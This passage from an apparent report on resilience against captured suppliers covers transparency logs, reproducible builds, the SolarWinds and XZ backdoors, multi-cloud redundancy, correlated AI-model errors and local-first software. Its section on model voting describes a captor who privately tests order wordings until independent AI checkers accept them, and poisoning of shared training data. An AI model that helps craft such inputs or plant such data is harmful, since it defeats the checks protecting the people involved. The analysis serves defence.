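4. It combines those two into a single root hash, which the operator signs along with the number of entries.

A laptop that receives release 3 can check that it is in the log without downloading the other seven. It computes the release's hash and asks for three more: the hash of release 4, the hash for 1–2 and the hash for 5–8. If combining them produces the signed root, release 3 is in the log. These three hashes are an inclusion proof. Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof:

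hashes needed ≈ log₂(number of entries)

A log with a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, and one with a billion needs about 30, or 960 bytes.

A consistency proof shows that the operator has added entries without changing old ones. Suppose the laptop saved the root when the log had six entries, and the log now has eight. The log sends the hashes for entries 1–4, 5–6 and 7–8. The laptop checks that the first two hashes combine into the old root and that all three combine into the new one. If the operator had altered any of the first six entries, no set of hashes would produce both roots.

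A transparency log exposes tampering only if someone keeps its old root hashes. Transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* warns that otherwise the operator could recalculate the whole tree with a tampered record in it, and nobody could tell. It recommends that operators publish their roots widely and that clients store copies.

### Witnesses

A dishonest operator could keep two logs, one for a victim and one for everyone else, and each would pass its own consistency checks. To prevent this, a log can use witnesses, independent organisations that each remember the last root they signed. A witness signs a new root only after checking a consistency proof from the old one. The laptop accepts a root only if at least *k* of *n* witnesses have signed it. Witnesses have little work to do because they don't inspect the releases.

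To keep up two histories, the operator needs *k* signatures on each. An honest witness signs only one history, but a corrupt witness can sign both. The number of corrupt witnesses the operator needs is therefore:

2*k* − *n*

Under a 3-of-5 rule, a log operator needs only one dishonest witness to get two conflicting histories approved, because that witness can sign both while two honest witnesses sign each one. A 4-of-5 rule raises the number of dishonest witnesses needed to three. As with approvers, absences block a stricter rule more often. If each witness is independently unavailable 10% of the time, a 4-of-5 rule has too few witnesses 8.1% of the time, more than nine times as often as a 3-of-5 rule. Witnesses can also expose conflicting histories by comparing the roots they have signed.

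### Rebuilding a program from its source

*reproduce.debian.net* (Levsen, 2026) calls a build reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can produce a bit-for-bit identical copy. The publisher releases the source and a list of the compilers and other tools it used. Independent rebuilders install the same tools on their own machines, compile the source and compare the hash of the result with the hash of the published program.

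If the hashes differ, someone may have tampered with the program, but the cause is usually innocent. Many programs include the date and time they were compiled or the name of the folder they were built in. Others vary with the time zone or include leftover log files. Engineers have to remove these differences first, or rebuilders will have too many false alarms to investigate.

Debian, a widely used version of the Linux operating system, has worked on this for more than a decade. Levsen gives these rates for software for ordinary 64-bit PCs in May 2026:

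| Debian software | Share that rebuilders reproduced |
|---|---|
| Next release, in preparation | 97.2% |
| Current stable release | 95.6% |
| Security updates for the stable release | 82.7% |

These tests repeat Debian's own build process as closely as possible. The Reproducible Builds project, which promotes the practice, lists 95.4% of packages for the next release as reproducible in a separate test that deliberately varies the conditions.

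In May 2026, Debian began blocking new packages from its next release if rebuilders can't reproduce them, and existing packages if they stop being reproducible (Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026)). Maintainers can ask for an exception, and existing packages that were never reproducible can stay for now.

Rates are much lower for Python packages, which many AI developers use. Reproducible Builds (2026) summarises a study of 12,180 popular releases in which two rebuilding tools produced identical files only 15.4% and 19.1% of the time. Among rebuilds that used equivalent source code, software that recognises harmless differences raised the share of matches to 60.2% and 78.9%. But a captor could try to disguise a harmful difference as a harmless one.

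Matching builds don't rule out a malicious compiler, since one that every rebuilder uses would put the same backdoor in every copy. *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* (Malka, 2025) describes efforts to build modern compilers step by step from a tiny starting program. One is 357 bytes, small enough for a person to examine.

### SolarWinds and XZ Utils

The attack on SolarWinds, which makes the network-monitoring program Orion, shows what these checks can catch. According to SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, attackers working for a state left the source code repository untouched and tampered with the build instead. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* explains that their malware replaced one source file during compilation and then restored the original. The backdoored releases came out between March and June 2020 with SolarWinds' signature. Up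 to 18,000 customers downloaded them, though SolarWinds estimates that the attackers hacked fewer than 100. The security company FireEye exposed the attack in December.

XZ Utils is a compression tool that most versions of Linux include. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed to it for about three years and became a trusted maintainer. In February 2024, Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor that would have let an attacker run commands on many servers. Most of the malicious code was in the public repository, disguised as test files. The script that activated this code was only in the release archive, a package of source code that Jia Tan prepared and signed. Five weeks later, the software engineer Andres Freund noticed that remote logins were taking half a second longer than usual and traced the delay to the backdoor (Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh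 server compromise*).

| Check | SolarWinds | XZ Utils |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Valid | Valid |
| Transparency log | The same releases for every customer | The same releases for everyone |
| Rebuilding from the official source | A mismatch from March 2020, visible to SolarWinds | A match, because the release archive contained the backdoor |
| Comparing builds from the repository and the release archive | No separate archive to compare | A mismatch from February 2024, visible to anyone who built it as Debian or Fedora does |

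Comparing SolarWinds' Orion software with a second build from the same source could have exposed the attack on it about nine months earlier. But the source is private, so customers couldn't have rebuilt it. SolarWinds would have needed reproducible builds and a second build machine that the attackers hadn't reached. It now builds its software in three separate environments, each with its own credentials, and compares the results.

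Comparing the backdoored XZ Utils release archive with the repository would have revealed differences, but innocent releases have many differences too. The archive for a later, clean version adds more than 26,000 lines in a single automatically generated file. *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected*, published by a Debian developer on Optimized by Otto, concludes that even a diligent packager could not reasonably have spotted the backdoor.

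Malka suggests compiling both versions of the source and comparing the finished programs, which should match if the extra files are harmless. In a test on NixOS, another version of Linux, the two programs were identical at first because the archive's backdoor activated only in builds that looked like Debian's or Fedora's. When Malka imitated those conditions, the program built from the archive was 48 kilobytes larger than the other.

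A more careful attacker could have put the activating script in the repository as well. The two builds would then have matched, and someone would have had to find the backdoor by reading the code or noticing odd behaviour, as Freund did.

### Sigstore, Go and Apple's AI servers

Sigstore is a free service for signing open-source software. A developer logs in with an ordinary account, such as a Google or GitHub account, and receives a certificate, valid for ten minutes, for a new signing key. The developer signs the release, records the signature in Sigstore's public log and discards the key. This leaves no old key for an attacker to steal, like the 2016 key used to break into Microsoft customers' mailboxes. Someone who takes over the developer's account can still sign malicious releases, but the signatures will appear in the log under the developer's name.

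When a programmer first downloads a version of a public package, the Go programming language's software by default compares the package's hash with the one logged in a database that Google runs, and refuses the package if they differ. The package's author therefore can't give one programmer different code from everyone else under the same version number.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. Apple puts the fingerprint of each release of its server software in a public log and publishes the software for researchers to inspect. Before sending a request, the phone checks the server's attestation and encrypts the request so that only servers running logged software can read it. An intruder who captured Apple's deployment system could install modified software on the servers, but phones would not send those servers any data.

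Apple doesn't publish most of the source code, so researchers have to study the finished programs and can't rebuild them. Apple also runs the log, designs the server chips and writes the phone software that does the checking. The design therefore protects users much better against an intruder in Apple's data centres than against Apple itself or a government that can compel it. AI companies could also log the system prompts they give their models, so that outsiders could see when these standing instructions change.

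### Who inspects the logs

The software's publisher is best placed to find a forged entry, since it knows what it released. But publishers don't always check the logs. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian company Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, one of Cloudflare's internet addresses, without Cloudflare's permission. The certificates, which prove a website's identity to browsers, appeared in public logs. Cloudflare offers customers a service that watches these logs, but it did not notice the certificates until September 2025. Fina said it had issued them for testing.

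In 2021, someone published a malicious Go package under a name resembling that of a popular database package. Once Google's download service had stored a copy, the attacker replaced the code in the public repository with a clean version. Programmers who reviewed the repository then saw harmless code but still got the malicious copy when they installed the package. The logged hash didn't match the clean code, but nobody publicly reported the problem for about three years.

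If the publisher itself has captured the control plane, outsiders have to check the software it releases. Apple offers researchers up to $1 million for finding serious flaws in Private Cloud Compute, but most open-source projects rely on volunteers. Levsen counts five or six rebuilding services for Debian, about five for Arch Linux and one for Fedora, and asks more people to set them up. Otherwise, users would have to trust Levsen's results. Debian's rebuilders don't yet compare their results through a transparency log.

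Automation can reduce the work. In a study of 2,984 Python packages that Reproducible Builds summarises, researchers tried to find the exact public repository version from which each release came. Version labels failed for 15% of the packages, which left reviewers more than 10.3 million changes to examine. Matching the files' contents cut that to fewer than 65,000. In 2026, a Debian developer launched Debaudit, which checks whether Debian's source packages match the original projects' releases and the Debian packagers' repositories. It would probably have missed the XZ backdoor, because Debian's copy matched Jia Tan's release archive, which already contained the backdoor.

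### Refusing unlogged releases

A transparency log does not stop a captor who has the signing key from releasing a malicious update, and thousands of laptops may install it before anyone reads the log entry. The log's main benefits are that it lets investigators find out exactly what was released and may deter a captor who wants to stay hidden.

Devices can refuse anything that isn't logged. Chrome and Safari already reject new website certificates without signed evidence that public logs have accepted them. Refusal helps most against targeted attacks. An attacker who has captured the control plane and wants to spy on fifty laptops must either put the special version in a log that the publisher and researchers can read, or send it to everyone and risk that someone examines it. A government that secretly orders a company to make a special update for one person faces the same choice. Refusal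 doesn't help against an attacker who is willing to wipe every laptop openly.

Devices could also wait a day after a release appears in the log before installing it, which would give rebuilders time to object. That could have stopped an attack like the one on SolarWinds if independent rebuilders had had access to the source code. It would have done little about the XZ Utils backdoor, which took five weeks to uncover. Like a staged rollout, the wait would also delay security fixes.

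A stricter policy is to refuse software that nobody has reproduced. Debian offers a tool, repro-threshold, that lets its installer require matching results from a chosen number of rebuilders. On one computer that Levsen checked, a strict rule would have blocked 60 of 2,268 packages because they were not reproducible. At the rates Levsen gives for May 2026, it would also block about one in six of Debian's security updates.

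*Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) argues that a central log suits robots poorly, because many work without internet access and operators in different places trust different publishers. In the paper's design, each site keeps its own list of trusted signing keys. In 4,000 simulated attacks, this design blocked every package that came from an untrusted or removed publisher, had been altered, or carried a forged signature.

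The tests did not include a trusted publisher who signs malicious software, which is the case where a log would help most. A site with only a list of keys cannot detect that it received a different version from everyone else. The publisher can deliver the log's inclusion proof and the witnesses' signatures with the software, so the robot can check them without internet access, although it won't receive later warnings.

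### Costs

Proofs take little computation, but logs can reveal private information. Sigstore's log may permanently record a developer's email address, and a company that logs internal software may disclose the names of unannounced products. Users also lose privacy if their devices request proofs from the log, because a browser that requests a proof for a website's certificate reveals which site the user is visiting (agwa.name, 2018). Google instead had its own servers do part of the checking for Chrome, reasoning that users already had to trust it for the browser. This doesn't protect users if the captor is Google or someone who controls its update system.

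Making software reproducible takes much more work. Debian's contributors have fixed 4,347 reproducibility bugs in 12 years, or about one a day, and each service that rebuilds the packages needs enough computers to compile them. App stores can undo some of this work by changing files before users get them. In October 2025, Reproducible Builds reported that Google's Play Store had broken reproducible builds for the messaging app Signal.

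Releases also become harder to reproduce as they age. In another study summarised by Reproducible Builds, researchers tried to rebuild 18,904 versions of Android apps from F-Droid, a catalogue of open-source apps. F-Droid had previously confirmed that all of them were reproducible. The researchers could still build 83%, and 94% of those were identical, so about 78% of the original set still passed. Most failures happened because software the apps depended on had disappeared. If publishers want investigators to be able to check old releases, they therefore have to archive the compilers and libraries as well as the source code.

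## Redundancy across clouds and AI models

Independent rebuilders are useful because one of them can be wrong or dishonest without fooling the others. Companies apply the same idea to their suppliers when they run a service on two clouds or ask several AI models the same question. How much this helps depends on how the clouds or models work together and what they have in common.

### Standby, active-active and voting

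In a standby arrangement, a second copy of the service takes over if the first fails. AWS's *Multi-Region fundamental 1* lists several kinds, from a "pilot light", where little more than the data is ready, to a hot standby, which is running at full size. In an active-active arrangement, both copies serve customers all the time, and if one fails, the other takes all the traffic. In a voting arrangement, three or more copies do the same work, and a program called a voter passes on the majority's answer.

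Two copies can also check each other. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) gives the example of the Airbus A310, which ran two different programs to control its slats and flaps. The system disconnected if their outputs differed too much, and the crew could still land using backup procedures.

| Arrangement | If one copy stops | If one copy gives wrong output |
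|---|---|---|
| Standby | The other takes over after a delay | Nothing happens, because the first copy still looks healthy |
| Active-active | The other carries all the traffic, if it has room | About half the users get the wrong output |
| Two copies that compare results | The service stops | The service stops |
| Voting among three | The other two continue while they agree | The other two outvote it |

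A standby doesn't protect against either problem if the company needs the failed provider's help to switch over. According to Akamai, which competes with AWS, some written failover procedures relied on AWS interfaces that were down in October 2025.

A captor can exploit redundancy across clouds. If the second cloud is a standby, someone who captures the first and keeps the service running will never trigger the switch. If both clouds serve traffic (active-active), a captor who holds one can knock the other offline and receive all the traffic. Replication also spreads damage, because a record deleted on one cloud soon disappears from the other. A copy that lags by a day gives staff time to notice, but switching to it after an ordinary outage would lose up to a day's work.

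### The effect of shared causes

Suppose each of two providers is down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their failures are independent, both are down 0.01% of the time, or 53 minutes a year. Now suppose that a share *β* of each provider's downtime comes from causes that take down both. If *p* is the downtime of each provider:

share of time both are down = *βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)²

With *β* at a tenth, this is 0.1% + 0.008%, or about 0.11%. That is 9.5 hours a year, eleven times as long as if the providers failed independently. A third provider would hardly help if the shared causes took it down too, since all three would still be down for 8.8 hours a year.

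Shared causes matter even more when providers are more reliable. If each provider is down only 0.1% of the time and the same tenth of that downtime comes from shared causes, joint downtime is about 100 times what it would be if failures were independent.

Storing a second copy of data with another provider makes a breach more likely. If each provider independently has a 1% chance of a breach and both hold the same data, the chance that at least one is breached is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%. Shared causes reduce this only slightly, to 1.89%. The company can avoid most of the extra risk by encrypting the standby copy and holding the key itself, but then it has to supply the key before the standby can take over.

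### What two clouds have in common

| Shared component | If it fails | If someone captures it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity provider | Administrators can't log in to either cloud | The captor can log in to both |
| Network edge, which directs visitors to the service | Customers can't reach either copy | The captor can send customers to a fake copy |
| Code libraries | One bug can crash both copies | One backdoor can open both |
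| The company's own deployment tool | Engineers can't update either copy | The captor can change or delete both |

Cloudflare's outage in November 2025 would have cut off a website running on two clouds if both copies were behind Cloudflare. The XZ Utils backdoor could likewise have reached Linux servers on any cloud.

Other shared components are harder to find. Rogers (2025), in *AWS outage*, warns that two providers may depend on the same data-centre landlord, network operator or power company, and that businesses can't realistically check all of these.

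The deployment tool is probably the most dangerous component for two clouds to share if someone deliberately tries to capture them, because it needs permission to change both. A company that wants to keep its second cloud out of a captor's control should give that cloud its own administrators and deployment tool. The company then has to do much of the work twice, which most companies buy a single deployment tool to avoid.

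### Evidence from the 2025 and 2026 outages

Rogers concludes that an application built to run on several clouds would not have suffered in the October 2025 AWS outage. Rogers infers this from how such applications work, not from a count of customers who stayed online.

The companies that published results mostly describe moves between regions, and both examples here come from companies promoting features they sell. SiliconANGLE's *AWS disruption prompts Snowflake to spotlight its cross-cloud recovery feature* (2025) reports the data company Snowflake's claim that more than 300 critical workloads continued with minimal interruption after moving to other cloud regions. Temporal's *How developers kept running during the AWS us-east-1 outage* describes moving, within 20 minutes, all the customers who had paid for a copy elsewhere, although a dependency problem delayed some of them.

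A second region was enough for these customers, but a second provider would have been more useful in some other outages. According to the Uptime Institute (2026), Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure both had outages across several regions in 2025, and customers who had planned to switch regions probably went down anyway.

There seem to be no published figures on how multi-cloud customers fared in 2026. A second provider with data centres in Bahrain could have helped companies that had to keep their data in the country, as long as drones had not hit those data centres too. Renting servers on another cloud would not have restored email during the Microsoft 365 outage of 12 November 2026, because only Microsoft runs Exchange Online. Companies would have needed a second email service with copies of their mailboxes.

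### What a second cloud costs

AWS says that a hot standby in another region doubles the cost of a workload. In *Public Cloud Costs Versus Resiliency*, Rogers puts the extra cost of spreading a simple application across zones at 45%. Full protection against regional failures more than doubled the cost, but a basic backup in another region raised the extra cost to only about 50%.

A second provider costs even more, because engineers have to make the application work with two sets of tools. Uptime Institute's *Comparative availabilities of resilient cloud architectures* estimated in 2022 that two clouds might deliver 99.9995% availability on average, or less than three minutes of downtime a year, but that in the worst case they would be only marginally better than two regions of one cloud.

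Suppose a service costs $1 million a year and a standby doubles that. If the standby prevents one 15-hour outage every five years, it pays for itself only if an hour offline costs more than about $333,000. Few companies lose that much. Cloudflare describes a handful of organisations that run critical systems on several clouds at once, usually because of regulations. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, recommends several regions for most purposes and several clouds only for the most critical applications. Leong argues in *Don’t Let the AWS Outage Erode Your Trust in the Cloud* that the AWS outage was typical in lasting less than a day and not affecting servers that were already running.

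Capture by the provider, or by a government acting through it, could last much longer than a day. A company with a working copy elsewhere could leave within hours instead of spending months on a move. That would greatly shorten how long the captor's reach lasts, but the company would first have to notice the capture.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

A voting arrangement needs copies that make different mistakes. Engineers hoped to get such copies of software by having separate teams write programs from the same specification, a technique called N-version programming. Knight and Leveson tested it with 27 students at two universities. Each student wrote a program that decided from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another.

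Each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on the same million test cases. Six never failed, and even the worst failed less than 1% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 that the study's statistics imply for independent failures. Eight programs failed together on two of those cases.

Some mistakes recurred because the problem was difficult in the same places for everyone. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, sets out the mathematics behind this effect. Suppose a tenth of cases are hard, and each of two programs fails on 55% of the hard cases and 5% of the easy ones. Each program then fails on 10% of cases overall, so independence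 would predict joint failures on 1%. The real figure is more than three times as high:

0.1 × 0.55² + 0.9 × 0.05² = 3.25%

Supporters of the technique disputed the result, and the two researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had tested only one small problem, and had originally concluded that voting might still work but would be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicted.

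### Repeating the test with AI

AI makes it easy to produce many versions of a program. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents, using models from several companies and three programming languages. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with 115 expected. The most common mistake was to compute the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

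Ron and colleagues then tested voting in every possible group of three programs. Voting cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst group 419 times, so voting removed the mistakes peculiar to one program. It was much less effective against mistakes that programs shared. The worst 5% of single programs failed at least 429 times, and the worst 5% of groups still failed 419 times.

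Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 224 programming problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. The average program was fully correct 88% of the time, and a vote of five was correct 91% of the time. The gain was 44% of what independent failures would have allowed.

### Shared errors in answers and forecasts

Models also give the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. For another group of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Part of this overlap may come from the questions, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others, but the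 overlap makes a vote among models less reliable, whatever its cause.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) gives a misleading main figure that seems to show even more overlap between models. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions whose answers were already known. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell exactly together. Spiro measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 for "yes", 0 for "no"). The outcome is the same for every model, which alone produces a high correlation. If two forecasters independently picked random numbers around 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and half the outcomes were "yes", their errors would have a correlation of 0.96. A more telling result is that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes",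 by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, because averaging their forecasts would not remove that bias.

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested majority voting among 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

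The vote beat the average model, which scored about 75%, but lost to the best one, partly because the weakest models had equal votes. Shared errors greatly reduced the vote's accuracy, since a majority vote of 15 independent models that were each right 75% of the time would have been right about 98% of the time. Manrique and colleagues also note that at least one model was right for 98.4% of questions, but with four options per question, the same would be true of 15 random guessers for 98.7% of questions.

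### Which kinds of diversity help

Using different models helps more than giving one model different instructions. When Nogueira and colleagues took all five programs from one model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible improvement. Changing the prompt style made almost no difference, and changing the programming language made a small difference.

Kim and colleagues found that models shared more errors when they came from the same company or had the same basic design. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. As models improve, they may therefore make fewer mistakes for a vote to catch, but a larger proportion of the remaining mistakes could be common to every model.

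Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to predict which pairs of AI models would fail separately. They collected answers to open-ended prompts from 38 models and measured how much space a compression program could save by compressing two models' answers together. A large saving means that the answers have patterns in common. Pairs with fewer patterns in common shared fewer errors on ten separate tests, after the researchers controlled for ability and similarity of meaning. The rank correlation was only −0.216, so the measure is a weak guide to any particular pair. Differences in meaning did not predict separate failure when the researchers controlled only for ability.

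Adding more models can't fully make up for shared errors. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, prove this for a simplified case in which every model has the same accuracy on true-or-false questions and every pair has the same underlying correlation, *ρ*. If each model is right 80% of the time and *ρ* is 0.5, the error rate can't fall below about 12%, however many models vote. If *ρ* is 0.1, the minimum is about 0.4%. Turkmen and colleagues therefore choose models by how much new information each adds, which worked better on three sets of questions than choosing the most accurate models.

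A different kind of checker may help more than another model. Ghanem points out that models from different companies may have learned from much of the same public data, whereas fixed rules and mathematical proofs don't depend on that data. If a model mistook a fake order for a genuine one, a rule allowing at most twenty laptop wipes a day would still block the rest, but it wouldn't stop the first twenty.

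### One captured provider among several

These studies measured honest errors. None of them tested a vote in which someone deliberately controls one of the models.

Suppose three models from different companies vote on whether each wipe order is genuine, and a captor controls one of them. The captor needs one more approval, like someone who controls one signer under a 2-of-3 rule. If each honest model wrongly approves one malicious order in ten, the chance that a malicious order passes is again 19% when their errors are independent, but only 10% when they always make the same mistakes. Either is much better than relying on the captured model alone, so voting could help against capture even if it adds little accuracy.

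But if the other two models are publicly available, a captor can privately test thousands of versions of an order on them and submit one that both accept. Shared errors make this search easier, because wording that fools one model is more likely to fool another. An attacker might also influence several models by planting text in public data that their developers all use for training. Ghanem cites research showing that such poisoning is practical at modest cost, but the studies of shared errors don't show whether one set of planted pages would affect several companies' models in the same way.

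Manrique and colleagues reached all 15 models through a single gateway, OpenRouter, which was convenient for research. In a real voting system, anyone who captured such a gateway could rewrite every answer. A company that wants protection from capture needs a separate connection to each provider and a voter that no provider controls. It also has to send every question to all three providers, so if each has a 1% chance of a breach, the chance that at least one exposes the company's data is nearly 3%.

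## Local-first and offline-capable software

Every extra provider a company uses receives a copy of its data. The company can instead choose software that keeps working and keeps data private without any provider's help.

In *Local-first software* (2019), Kleppmann, Wiggins and colleagues proposed making the copy of a document on the user's laptop or phone the primary one. Servers only assist, for example by storing backups or passing changes between devices. In a cloud application such as Google Docs, by contrast, the server holds the authoritative copy, and an edit that never reaches the server doesn't count. Kleppmann and colleagues suggest that developers ask whether every customer's application would keep working if all the servers shut down for good.

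Offline-capable software meets a weaker standard. It works for a while without a connection, but the server's copy may still be the one that counts. Several other practices also resemble local-first design:

| Practice | What users get | Why it isn't local-first |
|---|---|---|
| Caching | A temporary local copy | The server's copy overrides it |
| Self-hosting | A server that the customer runs | Users still depend on that server |
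| Open source | Code that anyone may read, change and run | The program may keep all its data on a server |
| Static stability | A service that runs on its last known configuration | Changes to the configuration have to wait for the control plane |

Git, which programmers use to track changes to code, comes close to the local-first ideal. Each programmer normally has a complete copy of the project and its history, so they can keep working if the website that hosts the shared copy disappears.

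### How two offline copies agree

If two people edit the same document offline, the software has to combine their changes later. Kleppmann and colleagues recommend conflict-free replicated data types (CRDTs), data structures designed so that any two devices with the same set of changes show the same result, whatever order the changes arrived in.

Suppose two administrators, Ana and Ben, share a list of laptops to replace. It has two entries, the reception laptop and the warehouse laptop. A simple CRDT could work like this:

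1. Each entry has a permanent ID, A1 for reception and A2 for the warehouse, so the software doesn't rely on line numbers.
2. Ana, on a train, adds the finance laptop. Her device records "insert A3 after A2".
3. Ben, on a plane, marks A1 as done and adds the payroll laptop. His device records both changes, the second as "insert B1 after A2".
4. When they reconnect, each device sends the changes that the other lacks.
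5. Both devices now have two entries to insert in the same place. A fixed rule, such as alphabetical order of IDs, puts A3 before B1 on both.

Both lists now read reception (done), warehouse, finance, payroll. If Ana and Ben had each set a different replacement date for the same laptop, no rule could determine which date was right, so the CRDT would keep both and the application or the users would have to choose.

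Kleppmann and colleagues built three prototypes this way, which their team of five used regularly and about ten outsiders tested. Conflicts were rarer than they had feared, partly because people who work together tend to divide up a document. The tests were informal and involved few people. Slowness and high memory use were serious problems, because the software had to keep every edit, down to single keystrokes, in case someone reconnected after six months away.

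The same history could help after an attack. If a captor takes over Ben's account and deletes the list, the deletion will spread to Ana's device like any other change, but Ana can go back to an earlier version.

### Ties that remain after disconnection

A program can store all its data locally and still stop working soon after a vendor cuts the customer off:

| Tie | What can happen after the cut-off |
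|---|---|
| Licence check | The program stops, or only lets users read their files |
| Expiring certificate | Devices refuse to connect to one another after a certain date |
| Sign-in | People who log out can't get back in |
| Hosted encryption key | The files are still on the disk, but nobody can open them |
| Forced update | The old version refuses to start until it has installed a new one |

Other ties don't stop the program but let outsiders see what it is doing. Stark and Wilkie's examples are monitoring tools that send logs abroad and AI features that send prompts to an outside service.

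Some programs have a licence lease, which lets them run offline for a fixed time before they have to check the licence again. Suppose a company has 10,000 laptops with 30-day leases, and each laptop renews its lease only when the old one runs out. If the renewal dates are evenly spread and the vendor stops renewing, the share of laptops still working after *t* days is:

1 − *t*/30

About 333 laptops stop each day. After ten days 6,667 still work, and after 30 days none do. If the laptops had instead renewed their leases every day, almost all would keep working for about 30 days and then stop together. That gives the company more time, but staff might not notice the problem until the last day unless someone monitors failed renewals.

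Either way, the lease only delays the shutdown that follows a cut-off. If the program also obeys an order to cancel the lease at once, the delay applies to just the laptops that are offline when the order goes out.

### Nayara Energy

On 18 July 2025, the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner backed by the Russian oil company Rosneft. Nayara owns about 8% of India's refining capacity and 7% of its filling stations, according to S&P Global. Microsoft, an American company, then suspended its services to Nayara. Nayara said Microsoft was restricting access to Nayara's own data and tools, even though it had fully paid for its licences (statement quoted in The Week, *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court*, 2025). It also accused Microsoft of acting on its own interpretation of the sanctions.

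Nayara sued, and Microsoft had restored the services by 30 July. Microsoft said it was committed to supporting all its customers and was in talks with the EU about continuing service, according to Lokmat Times' *Microsoft restores services to Russian oil firm Nayara Energy after court case* (2025). ThePrint reports that the Delhi High Court recorded the immediate complaint as resolved and allowed Nayara to return to court if the problem recurred. The case probably settled little about when a vendor may cut off a customer, although Nayara described the outcome as a decision in its favour.

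The refinery also reduced its operations that month. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes this to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts, so the reduction is not evidence that losing software slowed production.

### The International Criminal Court

In 2025, after the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had blocked his email. heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court* quotes Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, as saying that its measures had in no way included ending services to the court. Microsoft (2025) said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to "the disconnection of its sanctioned official".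 The statement did not say who had disconnected Khan.

Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge at the court, was also sanctioned in 2025. Whittaker (2026) reports in *It sure looks like the Trump administration is weaponizing sanctions to silence its critics* that Prost lost an Amazon account, the use of a credit card and access to Microsoft-hosted email.

By September 2026, the International Criminal Court had replaced Microsoft's software with openDesk (Nieuws.nl, *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft*, 2026). A company owned by the German federal government develops openDesk (heise online, *International Criminal Court Kicks Out Microsoft*). The court had spent the previous year adapting its systems, and it paid staff months in advance in case sanctions disrupted the payroll.

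On 9 October, the United States sanctioned the whole International Criminal Court and gave American companies six months to end their business with it. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the sanctions would cripple the court's "ability to operate against us" (Quell, 2026, *‘Piece by piece’: Trump administration vows to dismantle International Criminal Court*). The court called them an attempt to obstruct justice.

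Switching to openDesk removed one American supplier, but openDesk is open-source software that runs on servers somebody has to host, so it is not local-first. A local host can also come under pressure. In September, the Dutch cloud and email provider ProcoliX gave up its contracts with the International Criminal Court for fear of American sanctions, according to CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе. ИТ-компании рвут связи с Международным уголовным судом* (2026). The EU has a "blocking statute" that could forbid European companies to comply with the sanctions, though the Dutch foreign minister has called it the "nuclear option". The Swiss government is also testing openDesk as a replacement for Microsoft's software (Kobie, *Switzerland edges away from Microsoft with OpenDesk trial*, 2026).

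A 30-day lease would have been long enough for Nayara, whose dispute was over within days, but much too short for the ICC.

Vendors also cut off customers on their own initiative. Smith (2025), in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, told employees that Microsoft had disabled some services to a unit in Israel's defence ministry during a review of allegations in *The Guardian* about an Israeli military unit. Some people alarmed by Khan's loss of email will have welcomed this decision, but a vendor that can't cut off a court can't do so to a customer who misuses its products either.

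### Disconnected clouds

A disconnected cloud runs a provider's cloud software on the customer's own hardware, with a local control plane. This goes further than static stability, because administrators can still create servers and change permissions while the connection to the provider is down.

Microsoft's version is called Azure Local. Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, told British MPs in February 2026 that it can run disconnected "over a period of time" for certain workloads (Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). He also said that Microsoft was willing to defend its government customers in American courts. In October, Microsoft announced more tools for disconnected systems and for customers who want control of their encryption keys (Singal, *Microsoft expands sovereign cloud offerings as data control concerns grow*, 2026).

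A buyer should ask how long that period is and what ends it, since an expiring licence lease or certificate would have the same effect here as on a laptop. The only convincing test is to disconnect the system for longer than any lease lasts and see what stops working.

### Locally run AI models

The developer of an open-weight AI model publishes its weights, the learned numbers that determine its answers, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. The developer can't switch that copy off, alter it or read the prompts users give it.

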